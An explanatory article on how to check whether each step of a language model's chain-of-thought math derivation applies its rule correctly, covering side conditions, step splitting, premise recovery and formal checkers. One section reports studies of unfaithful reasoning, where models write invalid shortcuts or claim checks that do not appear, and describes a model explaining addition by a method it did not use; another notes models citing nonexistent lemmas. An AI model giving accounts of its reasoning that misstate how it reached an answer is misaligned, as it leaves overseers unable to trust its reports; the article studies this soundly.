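# Checking whether chain-of-thought mathematical derivations apply their rules correctly

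## What it means for a step to apply a rule correctly

A language model solving a math problem usually writes out its work before it gives an answer. This step-by-step text is called its chain of thought. To judge whether to trust the answer, a reader can check whether each line follows from what came before by a mathematical rule that holds in that situation.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) gives the school-level example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical model response states that one side is missing, invokes the Pythagorean theorem, computes c² = 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root to get 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

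A step is a part of a solution that makes one new claim and that a reader can judge as a unit, such as "c² = 169". Its premises are the statements it relies on, here the two side lengths given in the problem, 5 and 12. Its rule is the theorem, identity, definition or algebraic operation that should justify it, here the Pythagorean theorem. A side condition is a hypothesis that must hold before anyone can use the rule, here that the two sides meet at a right angle. If they met at 60°, the theorem would still be true, but the step would be wrong because c² would be 109.

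*FaithformBench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that translate model-written reasoning into formal language, defines a reasoning step as a piece of text that asserts a conclusion on the basis of some assumptions. In logical notation, the step has the form φ₁, …, φₙ ⊢ ψ, with the premises on the left and the conclusion on the right. For example, "a > b and b > c, so a > c" becomes a > b, b > c ⊢ a > c. This notation doesn't include the rule that was applied, and written solutions often leave it out too, so a checker may have to work out which rule the writer had in mind.

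### The test for a sound step

A step is sound if all of the following hold:

1. Its premises are established: the problem states them, earlier sound steps prove them, or they are known facts.
2. Its rule is a true statement of mathematics.
3. Every side condition of the rule holds in this case.
4. The rule yields exactly the claim that the step makes, and not something stronger or merely similar.

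People mostly go wrong on a rule's side conditions. A University of Toronto page explains the error in the old "proof" that 1 = 2, which starts from a = b and later divides both sides of an equation by a − b. Dividing both sides by the same number is valid only if that number is not zero, and a − b is zero because a = b. The argument amounts to inferring that 1 = 2 from the fact that 1 × 0 = 2 × 0.

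The requirement that the rule yield exactly the claim is easier to overlook. From c² = 169, algebra gives c = 13 or c = −13. To keep only 13, the solution also needs the fact that a length is positive, which people rarely write down. Nobody would mark the triangle solution wrong for omitting it. How much a solution may leave unstated depends on the reader, and some disagreements between checkers are really about how much it may omit.

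### A worked example

Take the limit of x² sin(1/x) / sin x as x tends to 0. L'Hôpital's rule looks like the obvious tool. It concerns a quotient f(x)/g(x) near some point, and it allows one to replace both functions by their derivatives: the limit of f/g equals the limit of f′/g′. It has these side conditions:

- f and g both tend to 0 at the point, or both grow without bound;
- both have derivatives near the point, though not necessarily at it;
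- g′ is not zero near the point, except perhaps at it;
- f′/g′ has a limit there, finite or infinite.

Now suppose a model writes this solution:

1. As x tends to 0, x² sin(1/x) and sin x both tend to 0.
2. Their derivatives are 2x sin(1/x) − cos(1/x) and cos x.
3. By L'Hôpital's rule, the limit equals the limit of the quotient of these derivatives.
4. That quotient has no limit as x tends to 0.
5. So the original limit does not exist.

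The solution reads well, and three of its five steps are fine. Step 1 is sound because x² sin(1/x) never exceeds x² in absolute value. Step 2 follows from the product and chain rules for x ≠ 0. The solution omits the condition that cos x must not be zero near 0, but cos x is close to 1 there, and most readers would let the omission pass.

The derivation goes wrong at step 3. The rule requires the quotient of derivatives to have a limit, and the solution has not shown that it does. In fact there is no limit, as step 4 correctly states. When x is tiny, the term 2x sin(1/x) is negligible and cos x is nearly 1, so the quotient behaves like −cos(1/x), which keeps swinging between −1 and 1. CUHK's *MATH2060B HW3 Solutions*, from an analysis course at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, make this precise with two sequences of points that both tend to 0. Where cos(1/x) = 1, for instance at x = 1/(2πn)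 for whole numbers n, the quotient tends to −1. Where cos(1/x) = −1, it tends to 1, so the quotient has no single limit as x approaches 0.

The conclusion in step 5 is false because the limit exists and is 0. The original quotient equals (x / sin x) · x sin(1/x). The first factor tends to 1. The second is at most |x| in absolute value, so it tends to 0, and so does the product. At x = 0.01, the quotient is about −0.005.

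When the quotient of derivatives has no limit, L'Hôpital's rule gives no information about the original quotient, which may or may not have a limit. *Standard Examples*, part of a University of British Columbia calculus text, has an example of each. As x approaches 0, x² sin(1/x) / x tends to 0, while x sin(1/x) / x, which is just sin(1/x), has no limit. The quotient of derivatives has no limit in either case, so a model that used the same five-step argument on the second example would reach a true conclusion by the same bad inference. Students make this mistake often enough that a Rutgers exercise has them find it in a friend's work on (x² + sin x)/x² for large x. The friend applies the rule twice, gets (2 − sin x)/2, sees no limit and gives up on the original, whose limit is 1.

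One could argue about which step contains the first error. Textbooks often attach a condition to the equation of limits, such as UBC's "provided this second limit exists". With that condition, step 3 would be correct, and the first error would be step 5, which draws a conclusion from the second limit's nonexistence that the rule does not support. But step 3 as written asserts the equality without the condition, so it is the first error, and step 5 follows from it.

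A bad rule can also produce a right answer. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 correctly gives 1/4, but the same method wrongly gives 3/4 for 36/64. Checking the answer therefore cannot replace checking the steps. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem in model-written solutions, based on thousands in which experts marked the first wrong step.

### Kinds of error

The ways of failing the test differ a good deal in what a checker needs in order to notice them.

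- A calculation error is a slip in arithmetic or algebra, such as computing the hypotenuse above as 16. Redoing the calculation exposes it.
- A misapplied theorem is a real theorem used where one of its side conditions fails or nobody has shown that it holds, or used to conclude more than it states. Step 3 of the limit solution is one.
- A hidden premise is a claim that the step needs but that neither the earlier text nor the cited rule supplies. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, describe a proof in which Gemini 2.5 Flash declared two probability measures equivalent, called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", and deduced the rest correctly. The claim is false in three dimensions, and the problem had been set precisely to probe it.
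- A fabricated citation is a reference to a paper, lemma or theorem that does not exist. On a question in algebraic topology, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee report, models cited lemmas that the named authors never wrote.
- Circular reasoning assumes what it sets out to prove. The example in UBC's text is a student who finds the derivative of xⁿ by applying L'Hôpital's rule to (xⁿ − aⁿ)/(x − a), which requires differentiating xⁿ.
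- An inherited error is a false claim that comes from an earlier mistake by valid reasoning. If a solution gets x = 2 where it should have x = 3, every later line may obey the rules of algebra and still be false.

Zheng and colleagues point out that what counts as a correct step becomes debatable after the first mistake, so they ask only for the earliest error. Types of error are also hard to separate. Zheng and colleagues list mathematical, logical, conceptual and completeness errors, but did not make their annotators choose among them because they thought classifying the errors was intractable. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee put hidden premises and misapplied theorems under one heading, "premise smuggling". Separating the two is useful because a misapplied theorem usually has a name, so a checker can look up its conditions and compare them with the step, while there may be nothing to look up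 for a hidden premise.

A checker is any system that judges steps, and there are three broad kinds. The first is a general language model prompted to criticise a solution step by step. The second is a process reward model, which developers train on examples of good and bad steps to score new ones. The third is a formal or computational tool. A computer algebra system, for example, can confirm the derivatives in step 2. A proof assistant such as Lean, which accepts a formal proof only if every inference is valid, would reject step 3 until someone proved that the quotient of derivatives has a limit.

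### The written derivation and the model's actual process

All of these checkers examine text, which might not describe the computation that produced the answer. When it does not, researchers call the chain of thought unfaithful.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for this in written competition solutions. They took 215 problems from the Putnam, a hard North American undergraduate competition, leaving out those with answers that a model could easily guess. Six models attempted the problems, and the researchers kept only the solutions with correct answers. An automated judge identified the steps that the written argument depends on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then answered eight yes-or-no questions about individual steps, including whether the step makes an obviously invalid deduction and whether the solution ever acknowledges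 it. The researchers instructed it not to penalise standard techniques or steps that an expert could follow. They then read every flagged solution themselves, and they call the cases they confirmed "unfaithful illogical shortcuts".

Of 69 correct solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 13 (18.8%) contained at least one shortcut. With extended thinking, which has the model reason at length before it replies, 5 of 114 did (4.4%). The figures were 3 of 81 (3.7%) for DeepSeek V3 and 2 of 172 (1.2%) for DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length by design. The samples are small, so the 95% interval around 18.8% runs from about 10% to 29%. Arcuschin and colleagues treat the rates as lower bounds. The models are also old now, so the examples are probably more useful than the percentages.

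One of those examples resembles the L'Hôpital case. While solving a 2015 problem about an infinite sum over triangles with whole-number sides, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 2 + 4 + 8 + … = 2/(1 − 2) = −2. The formula for a geometric series is a real theorem, but it requires a ratio strictly between −1 and 1, and the ratio here is 2. The step gave a negative value for a sum of positive numbers, yet the final answer, 17/21, was correct. In a 2024 problem, the same model had to find every n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. It tried one triple for n = 2, which failed, and then correctly stated that there were no solutions for any n ≥ 2, citing a "careful examination of the constraints" that does not appear in its solution.

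This might show that the text misreports the process, or only that the model made a mistake and got lucky. Arcuschin and colleagues tested the second possibility by having models grade their own solutions in a fresh conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked a step as clearly illogical in all 13 of its shortcut solutions, but also in 40 of the other 56. The step-level figures are more convincing, since it flagged 17 of the 21 shortcut steps and only 88 of the other 1,240. So the model could often recognise the bad step, at least when asked about it directly.

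A later study found the same pattern without using a language model as judge. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had 24 models write proofs in a very small formal language, where a program can locate the first substantive error. Even the top models often wrote invalid inferences that they rejected when shown them on their own, so a model that knows a rule can still break it in the middle of a proof.

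The written steps can also be sound when the model used a different process to reach its answer. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table of approximate sums, then explained that it had added digit by digit and carried the one. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) reports that models trained on artificial arithmetic skipped an intermediate step more often when the numbers in the problem allowed a shortcut. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports that, for one problem, an intervention raised a measure of unfaithfulness in the answer from almost zero to 0.125 while the visible derivation stayed valid.

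A derivation proves its conclusion if every step is sound, however the model arrived at it. But the derivation is much weaker evidence about how the model will handle the next problem.

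## Splitting a written solution into steps

The limit solution in the previous section came with numbered steps, but models mostly write running text, which has to be split into steps before a checker can evaluate them.

A long step can hide an inference. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) have several language models look for mistakes in the same solution and then settle on a joint verdict. In one olympiad solution they show, a single step claims that every root of rᵏ + rᵏ⁻¹ + … + r − k = 0 other than 1 has absolute value below 1, then uses this to find the limit of a sequence. The claim is false for k = 2, where the polynomial is (r − 1)(r + 2) and has the root −2. The step's triangle-inequality argument only rules out other roots with absolute value exactly 1. Splitting the step into "no other root has absolute value 1" and "so the others are all below 1" would make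 the gap hard to miss, whereas in a long step a checker has to find it among sentences that look fine.

A step can also be too short. If "By L'Hôpital's rule, we have:" is a step on its own, it is neither true nor false, and the equation on the next line is separated from the rule that should justify it.

Every later label also depends on how the solution was split. "The first error is in step 3" is useless to someone who has split the same solution differently, so Wang and colleagues keep a benchmark's own step boundaries when they score their system against human labels.

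### Cutting at punctuation and blank lines

The simplest method splits the text into sentences. Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues (2026) begin this way in *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems*. Their program cuts at every line break and after any full stop, question mark or exclamation mark followed by a space. This keeps 3.14 whole but wrongly splits a sentence after an "i.e." in the middle. A sentence can also contain more than one inference. "Since 2x = 8, x = 4, so x² = 16" contains two, which the program leaves together. It also cuts a sentence that runs through a displayed equation into several pieces.

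Most published work splits a solution at blank lines and treats each paragraph as a step. Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, cite the precedent of PRM800K, a 2023 dataset in which people labelled the steps of model-written solutions and newlines marked where each step ended. They think paragraph breaks often fall where a person would see a new subgoal, but concede that researchers have done little to test different ways of splitting solutions.

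Splitting at blank lines works badly when a model puts blank lines around its equations. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows a solution by a small Qwen model in which the ninth piece is just "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" and the tenth is the equation. Wang and colleagues add that a blank line can fall inside a block of code, a long derivation or a list of cases. If a model mostly uses single line breaks, its whole solution may end up as one step.

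Wang and colleagues therefore cut at a blank line only if the text before it ends in a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. They don't cut after a colon, so "we have:" stays with its equation. But if a displayed equation has no full stop, or has one inside the closing LaTeX bracket, this pattern wrongly puts the next claim in the same step. It also doesn't split text at single line breaks. Wang and colleagues would prefer a dedicated splitting model, but use the pattern because they don't have one.

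### Letting a model choose the cuts

A general language model can also read the whole solution and mark where each step begins. Wang and colleagues decided against this because the cuts change from one run to the next and because the model may alter the text while copying it. The second problem is more serious for a checker, because a model that corrects a sign error while copying removes the error the checker should find.

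In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to split a model's reasoning into steps so they could compare it before and after further training. To prevent missing or altered text, they required GPT-5.4 to return a list of verbatim pieces that reproduce the original, character for character, when joined in order. They also warned it not to stop at the first final answer, because models often go on to check or rederive their results. A program can test the rule by joining the pieces and comparing the result with the original. However, the cuts can pass this test without being sensible, since a single piece containing the entire text would pass, and Pardinas and colleagues leave the size of a step to GPT-5.4's judgement.

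Aichberger and colleagues avoid copying altogether. They hold the text fixed and use the model only to decide on boundaries:

1. A program cuts the text into fragments at sentence ends and line breaks, as above.
2. It feeds the fragments to the model one at a time. After each, the model predicts a single token.
3. If that token opens a step marker, the current step ends there. Otherwise the next fragment joins it.

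Each step is a stretch of the original text, so the model cannot change the solution, and using one token per decision takes little compute. The prompt describes a step as one self-contained logical unit, such as a calculation or the use of a theorem, and tells the model to cut whenever the case is ambiguous. In an example trigonometry solution, one step divides an equation by cos²a cos²b. This is valid only if neither cosine is zero, and a checker is more likely to check this condition when the division is a separate step.

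The model can only join fragments, so a sentence with two inferences remains one step. Aichberger and colleagues also stop after ten steps because they only need a place from which to retry a failed solution, whereas a checker would have to continue to the end.

Xiong and colleagues instead train the solver to mark its own steps as it writes. They call these steps chunks and define them by purpose:

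- A chunk has one clear objective, such as setting up an equation or carrying out one self-contained calculation.
- Its lines form an unbroken line of reasoning.
- A new chunk begins when the solution enters a new phase, for example when it moves from solving for a variable to verifying the answer.

To make training data, Llama-3.1-70B split each correct solution by these rules eight times, and only the versions that reproduced the original exactly were kept. Fine-tuning two Qwen models on this data reduced the average number of steps from 9.6 to 6.0 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 9.9 to 6.8 for the 7-billion-parameter model, and neither became less accurate on a standard set of problems. One wrong step would be about 10% of the smaller model's average solution under blank-line splitting and about 17% with chunks, so error rates per step are not comparable between studies that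 split solutions differently.

A chunk with a single purpose can still contain several inferences. In the Qwen example, the chunk that begins "Similarly, for the second term" ends with a formula for the magnitude of a complex quotient and contains at least two mistakes. The solution simplifies x + yi − i + 2 to (x + 2) + yi, dropping the −i, and then computes the magnitude by adding terms from the denominator to the numerator. A checker that marks the whole chunk wrong is correct, but it doesn't show the reader where the mistakes are. Splitting the solution at blank lines puts these mistakes in different pieces.

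The method also requires a solver that one can fine-tune. All the training examples were correct solutions, so it is less clear how well the solver splits its incorrect solutions into steps.

### Does the cut affect error detection?

There is very little evidence on this. Xiong and colleagues trained small checkers on solutions split either at blank lines or into chunks, then tested how well they found the first error in ProcessBench's solutions. The score, out of 100, is the harmonic mean of a checker's accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones. The table includes two rules for labelling whether a training step was good, both based on how often continuations of a solution succeed.

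| Training of the checker | Blank lines | Chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, first labelling rule | 27.5 | 27.2 |
| Supervised, second labelling rule | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, first labelling rule | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, second labelling rule | 31.0 | 36.2 |

Using chunks added about 4 or 5 points with reinforcement learning and nothing without it. Xiong and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning is harmed more by noisy, uninformative steps. But their checkers trained with reinforcement learning also write an analysis before each verdict, while the supervised ones do not, so perhaps a checker benefits from fuller steps only if it reasons about them.

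In the experiment, chunking changed where solutions were split, but it also reduced the training data from 5.5 million steps to 3.5 million and required a new label for each new step. The steps in ProcessBench were already fixed. Measuring the effect of splitting directly would require giving one checker the same solutions split in several ways.

Gwak and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that very coarse steps lose information. They measure how smoothly a model's uncertainty changes from step to step, and use this to choose among five attempts at a problem. When blank lines separated the steps, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 53% on the AIME 2025 competition if they chose its smoothest attempts and 27% if they chose the least smooth. When they used blocks of 2,048 tokens as steps instead, both choices scored 40%, and the two also tied for every other model and competition in that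 test. Gwak and colleagues count this as robustness because the order did not reverse, but the ties mean that smoothness no longer helped pick better attempts. Their other measure, the variance of uncertainty over the whole text, mostly still helped. These results concern picking good attempts, which is a different task from finding a wrong step.

### Raw reasoning traces

Splitting is easiest on a clean final solution, where nearly every paragraph contains a claim. The reasoning a model writes before its answer, often called a reasoning trace, is much messier. Xiong and colleagues found that, for most open reasoning models, splitting at blank lines produces more than 150 steps of only about 30 tokens each.

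Many of these steps add nothing. Pardinas and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to classify the steps in their model's traces on AIME 2025 problems. Before further training, 21.4% of the steps only repeated something or filled space, 5.6% abandoned a failing approach, and 5.3% checked an earlier result. Training reduced repetition and filler to 14.2% of steps, while checks rose to 8.1%.

In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) prompted three open models for their current best answer after every step. In traces that ended correctly, the right answer first appeared within the first third of the steps on average. Verification and restated conclusions were much more common after that point.

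A piece of a trace may not be a step in the sense of making a new claim. "Maybe try small cases first," for example, is neither right nor wrong, so a checker needs a third label for text that makes no claim. A repeated claim needs only one check, as long as it is the same claim each time.

If the model also writes a clean solution after its reasoning trace, the solution is simpler to check than the trace. With closed models, it may be the only option. Belkhiter and colleagues left out o3 and Claude 3.7 because these models show users only summaries of their reasoning.

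### Errors that the model takes back

Suppose a model writes this about the triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm:

1. c² = 25 + 144 = 159.
2. So c is about 12.6.
3. Wait, 25 + 144 is 169.
4. So c = 13, and the perimeter is 30 cm.

A checker that looks for the earliest false statement will reject a derivation that makes a mistake and then corrects it. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) labels the steps of raw traces more forgivingly, counting a mistake as an error only if no explicit self-correction accompanies it. The labelling prompt doesn't specify how soon the correction has to come. It also labels a step a "reversion" when the model needlessly doubts correct work and retreats from it. "Wait" can introduce either a correction or a reversion, so the labeller has to work out whether the earlier step was right before choosing a label.

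Liu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to label the steps written by Qwen3.5-27B, and report that 0.3% were errors and 1.0% were reversions. By these figures, the model withdrew correct work about three times as often as it left a mistake in place. The 0.3% excludes mistakes that the model withdrew, so it understates how often the model wrote something false. A checker meant to measure that should label withdrawn errors separately.

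If the question is whether the derivation proves its conclusion, forgiving a withdrawn error seems right. When the model retracts the 159 in step 1, the checker must also discard step 2, because it depends on step 1, even though the inference is valid and the model never corrects it by name. If the model later used the 12.6 from step 2, that later step would be the error, because its premise no longer stands. A silent switch from 159 to 169 should not count as a retraction, since the text would then assert both values. The checker also needs to check the correction like any other step, because a model that changes a correct 169 to 159 makes its first error there.

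All this depends on knowing which earlier statements each step uses, and written solutions often leave that unstated.

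## Finding the premises and the rule behind each step

The simplest way to find out which statements a step uses is to have the model list them as it writes. In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) proposed a format for this called Natural Program. The model numbers the facts in the problem, continues the numbering through its own steps, and starts each step with the numbers of the statements it relies on. The triangle solution would look roughly like this:

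- #1. A right triangle has legs of 5 cm and 12 cm.
- #2. What is its perimeter?
- #3. (by #1) c² = 25 + 144 = 169.
- #4. (by #3) c = 13.
- #5. (by #1, #2, #4) The perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm.

The same model, with a different prompt, then checks one step at a time. It reads only that step and the statements the step cites, and answers yes or no. The whole solution fails if any answer is no.

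Ling and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5-turbo on six kinds of problem, four of them mathematical, using 50 sound and 50 flawed solutions of each kind. When the model judged a whole solution at once, it was right 52% of the time, which is close to chance. It accepted 97% of the sound solutions but caught only 7% of the flawed ones. When it checked each step separately and saw only the statements that step cited, its accuracy rose to 69%. It caught 54% of the flawed solutions but also rejected 15% of the sound ones.

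When the model still checked each step separately but saw every earlier statement, accuracy fell to 57%, so hiding irrelevant statements seems to account for most of the improvement. The worked example of a check in the prompt also mattered. Without it, accuracy was 53% even when the model saw only the cited statements. The method didn't help on a word puzzle in which every step depends on all the previous ones, so there are no irrelevant statements to hide. These percentages are for GPT-3.5-turbo, which is long out of date, so they are mainly of historical interest.

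A step's citations can be wrong even when its calculation is correct. One problem gives March's rainfall as 0.81 inches and April's as 0.35 inches less. The model correctly computed 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 but cited only the second fact, so the checker rejected the step. Ling and colleagues count this as a success because the citation was wrong, but it is a false alarm for someone checking only the mathematics.

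Natural Program also lets a step use common knowledge, such as the number of days in November, without listing it as a premise. The checker is supposed to flag any such fact that is false. The model therefore doesn't have to list trivial facts, but a step can depend on an unstated premise without breaking the format.

### Recovering premises from an ordinary solution

Most solutions don't come with citations. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, have a model add them afterwards. They define the premises of a step as a set of earlier steps, counting the problem itself as step 0, that satisfies two conditions:

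- The set is sufficient, meaning that one can verify the step from it alone.
- The set is minimal, meaning that one can no longer verify the step after removing any member.

Let F(s | P) = 1 if one can verify step s from the set P, and 0 otherwise. Then P is a set of premises for s if F(s | P) = 1 and F(s | P without p) = 0 for every p in P.

A step can have more than one such set of premises. If a solution derives c = 13 in step 4 and repeats it in step 7, step 8 could take the value from either. Labelled data usually records only one choice, so a model that picks the other loses marks for a reasonable answer.

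Mukherjee and colleagues tried two ways of finding premises. In the first, they gave the model the problem and the solution so far, and asked for all of a step's premises in one query. In the second, they asked about each pair of steps separately. For a ten-step solution, the first method takes ten queries. The second takes 55, one for each of the 45 pairs and ten more to ask whether each step uses the problem statement.

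Asking about pairs worked worse, although it looks more careful. Recall here is the share of the true premises that the model finds, and precision is the share of its proposed premises that are true. On correctly solved grade-school problems, asking about pairs raised GPT-4o's recall from 94% to 99% but cut its precision from 89% to 75%. On solutions with deliberately inserted errors, recall also fell, from 95% to 79%. The model tended to accept indirect premises, such as treating the step that finds c² as a premise for the perimeter calculation, which uses c but not c². The later error-finding system in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) uses one query per step, after setting aside sentences that make no checkable claim, such as "Let us consider this approach".

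Mukherjee and colleagues built a dataset, PERL, to measure this. Llama 3.1 8B wrote solutions to problems from four sources: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and two collections of training problems, Orca-Math and MetaMathQA. PERL has 607 of these solutions. In 203 the final answer is right, in 214 it is wrong, and in 190 GPT-4o inserted an error into a correct solution and adjusted the later steps to match. OpenAI's o1-preview labelled the premises and errors. Two of the researchers checked a tenth of the data and disagreed with the premise labels in 4 of 71 samples and the error labels in 5.

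The table gives precision and then recall, in percent, with one query per step.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | Orca-Math | MetaMathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66 / 89 | 51 / 82 | 55 / 80 | 54 / 81 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81 / 98 | 70 / 97 | 71 / 97 | 73 / 96 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67 / 64 | 56 / 60 | 63 / 73 | 56 / 62 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 84 / 95 | 73 / 89 | 74 / 91 | 76 / 91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73 / 86 | 58 / 69 | 60 / 74 | 61 / 77 |
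| GPT-4o | 86 / 94 | 69 / 90 | 71 / 92 | 75 / 90 |

The larger models find about nine in ten premises or more, but outside GSM8K roughly a quarter to a third of the premises they propose are unnecessary. These models all date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. But the solutions are short and simple. They average 7.3 steps, and the longest chain of dependent steps in each averages about 6, so most steps build on the one before. A long proof that uses a lemma from several pages earlier would be a harder test.

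### Separating a wrong step from an inherited error

Once every step has its premises, the solution becomes a graph, with an arrow from each premise to the step that uses it. Mukherjee and colleagues use the graph in three checks:

1. A model reads the step in isolation and looks for calculation errors. If the step contains no calculation, it passes.
2. A model reads the problem, the step and its premises, and decides whether the step follows. The prompt tells it to assume that the premises are correct.
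3. A program searches the graph. If a step passed both checks but has a wrong premise, the program labels it an accumulation error, which is their name for an inherited error.

Suppose a solution to the triangle problem contains these steps:

1. c² = 25 + 144 = 159.
2. So c is about 12.6.
3. The perimeter is about 29.6 cm.
4. The area is 5 × 12 / 2 = 30 cm².

Step 1 fails the calculation check. Step 2 passes the first two checks but inherits the error because it depends on step 1, and step 3 inherits it from step 2. Step 4 uses only the problem statement, so it is still sound. A method that stops at the first error would not check the area, while the graph shows that the reader can keep it.

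Inherited errors are common, making up 741 of the 1,505 faulty steps in PERL. Models are also bad at spotting them unaided. The table shows the percentage of steps of each kind that the model labelled correctly in GSM8K solutions with wrong answers.

| Kind of step | Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | GPT-4o, all earlier steps | GPT-4o, premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
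| Sound | 97 | 89 | 96 | 94 |
| Wrong in itself | 61 | 75 | 48 | 55 |
| Inherited error | 12 | 58 | 13 | 45 |

Mukherjee and colleagues report an overall accuracy gain of 6 to 16 percentage points, but individual results vary more. Qwen 2.5 72B gained 17 points on GSM8K, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 5 on MATH. Using the true premises from PERL instead of those the model found made little difference for the larger models, so mistakes in finding premises did not limit their accuracy much.

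The gain is smaller if the goal is only to find the first error. In the table, GPT-4o improves by 7 points on steps that are wrong in themselves and by 32 on inherited errors, which the program identifies. Some of the improvement may also come from asking simpler questions rather than from hiding irrelevant steps. In the baseline, the model answers one question with four possible labels, while in the new method it answers two narrower questions and the program handles the third.

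Showing models only the premises also causes more false alarms. On MATH solutions with correct answers, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 99% to 92% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 96% to 78%.

Mukherjee and colleagues argue that recall matters much more than precision, because a missing premise can make a step impossible to verify while an extra one is harmless. That seems right for the second check but not for the graph search. If a model wrongly listed step 1 as a premise for the area, the program would label a sound step an inherited error. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which an arrow should mark an immediate dependency. If step A supports step B and B supports the answer, an arrow from A to the answer counts as an error unless the answer also uses A directly.

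A checker can also handle inherited errors without finding premises. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, go through the solution in order and judge each claim using only the earlier claims that have passed. In the triangle example, the checker would discard c² = 159 and then find nothing to support c ≈ 12.6. Because its judgments are often uncertain, the checker estimates the probability that each claim follows from the earlier claims it has kept. It then keeps the claim at random, with that probability, repeats the whole process many times, and averages the probabilities to score each step.

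You et al. prove that, for m steps, ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²) runs are enough to put every score within ε of its true average with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, ten steps with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 need 300 runs, or up to 3,000 judgements. The guarantee covers only the randomness of the sampling, so if the judge accepts a false theorem, more runs won't correct the resulting errors.

On very long synthetic chains, the method reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 90.3%, 27.6 points above earlier methods. On PRMBench, a benchmark of mathematical solutions with labelled errors, it did no better than a model that judged every step in one reading. The method scored 64.0% against 64.3% with GPT-4o-mini, and 63.6% against 67.5% with Qwen3-4B. It seems most useful when one early mistake affects many later steps.

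### Naming the rule

A graph of steps shows the premises of each inference but not the rule that produces the conclusion. This was deliberate in PERL, where the labelling prompt told o1-preview to treat mathematical principles as part of step 0, together with the problem. The graph therefore has no separate node for the Pythagorean theorem and doesn't record that the theorem needs a right angle.

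One remedy is to record the rule in a separate field. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) train a model to write a structured record for each reasoning step. The record contains an identifier, the statements the step depends on, a conclusion in formal notation, and the name of a rule, such as modus ponens, which derives B from A and "if A then B". A prover tests each record separately, and the model receives the full reward only if its answer is right and every record passes.

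On hard logic puzzles, a small Qwen model trained this way got 93% of answers right, compared with 91% for one rewarded only for its answers. But a language model used as a judge rated both the answer and the reasoning sound in 76% of cases for the first model and 22% for the second.

The prover tests whether the conclusion follows from the listed statements, so a record with the wrong rule name could apparently still pass. This does little harm in logic puzzles, because rules like modus ponens need only their input statements. The name matters more in ordinary mathematics, where the checker uses it to look up the rule's side conditions. Theoria, which attaches a typed justification to each change between steps, and VeryTrace, which uses deduction schemas, also record how a step reaches its conclusion.

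The rules a model states are often incomplete. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) had one model solve 1,500 geometry problems and state its rules in words, then had a second model compare these with descriptions of the theorems each problem called for. The second model rated the rules correct in 67.4% of the cases it assessed on easy problems, 56.2% on medium ones and 19.4% on hard ones. On hard problems it rated 97.8% at least partly correct, so the first model usually included relevant ideas but left out something the solution needed. These ratings all come from a model, and people checked only ten cases from an earlier pilot.

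Many steps don't name a rule. "25 + 144 = 169" doesn't need one, because a checker can redo the sum. For a less obvious step, the checker has to guess the rule, and it may guess a better one than the writer used. For example, a writer can get "16/64 = 1/4" validly by dividing top and bottom by 16, or invalidly by cancelling the sixes, and a checker can't tell which from the equation alone. If the aim is to decide whether the derivation proves its conclusion, accepting the step seems fair, since a valid rule does give that result. But if the text says "cancelling the sixes", the checker should judge that rule and reject the step.

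Recognising a theorem can be difficult even for strong models. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *TREAT*, rewrote the conditions of well-known theorems in equivalent but unfamiliar forms and asked six models to name each theorem. For instance, a ≤ b can become "there is some s ≥ 0 with b = a + s". The test used 160 theorems that every model had marked as known in their standard form, with six versions of each.

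GPT-5.4 Pro did best, naming the right theorem in 60.7% of cases. It gave no name in 17.8%, and about a quarter of the names it did give were wrong. Qwen3 Coder 480B named a theorem for only half the items, but 94% of its names were right. Qwen's pattern may be preferable for a checker, because a wrong name leads the checker to test the wrong conditions. The disguises are more contrived than most steps in real solutions, so these figures probably understate how well models recognise a theorem in ordinary use.

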